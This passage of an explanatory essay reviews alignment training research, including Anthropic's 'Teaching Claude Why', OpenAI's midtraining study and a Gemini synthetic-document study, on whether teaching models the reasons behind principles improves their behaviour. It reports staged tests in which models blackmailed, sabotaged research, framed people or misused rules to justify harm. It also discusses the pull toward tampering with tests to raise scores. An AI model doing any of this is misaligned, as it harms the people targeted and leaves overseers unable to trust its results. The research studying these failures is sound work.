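They then compared three versions of the principles: five rules alone, the same rules with explanations, and the same rules with detailed sub-rules of about the same total length. Explanations and sub-rules both reduced misbehaviour. Explanations were better at preventing models from misusing a rule to justify a harmful act, because stating a rule's purpose leaves less room to misread it. In one model, the rate of such misuse fell from 20 percent to 2 percent with explanations and to 12 percent with sub-rules.

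Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found a similar pattern in Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 gave in to staged temptations to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted similar temptations reduced the rate only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, but the second set may have been better in other ways because a model wrote it under extra instructions.

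In the most efficient training data, the user rather than the assistant faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of conversations staged to tempt the assistant, and they improved behaviour more in a broader test. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, the rate of misbehaviour went back up to 19 percent.

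OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. The company trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly. The documents also explained why each AI avoided the alternative. The company then trained both copies in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The copies differed on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but they showed no consistent difference in more realistic conversations and did about equally well on average on tasks where they acted as agents.

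The experiments conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's documents described how fictional AIs behaved and did not set out principles for the model itself. OpenAI also deliberately left out safety training to measure the documents' effect alone, whereas Li and colleagues got their large improvements only by combining documents with examples. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes the same combination in Google's Gemini 3 Flash, where the traits carried over to new settings and the conversational examples made them robust. Reasons probably help a model interpret examples and may do little on their own.

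A model could also learn the reasons as facts about how Claude is supposed to think. Kutasov and colleagues found some evidence of this: after training on documents about the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". This difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, which never resorted to blackmail in the tests. Even a model that behaves well may therefore have learned the reasons without caring about them, though a difference in self-description is weak evidence about what drives its behaviour.

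None of this training removes the incentive to exploit a scorer. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would make a model less likely to learn to cheat in training environments that encourage it. Even if a model has been trained on an excellent explanation of why it shouldn't tamper with a test, each further round of training will push it toward tampering if tampering raises its score. They think developers will also have to find a way to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.
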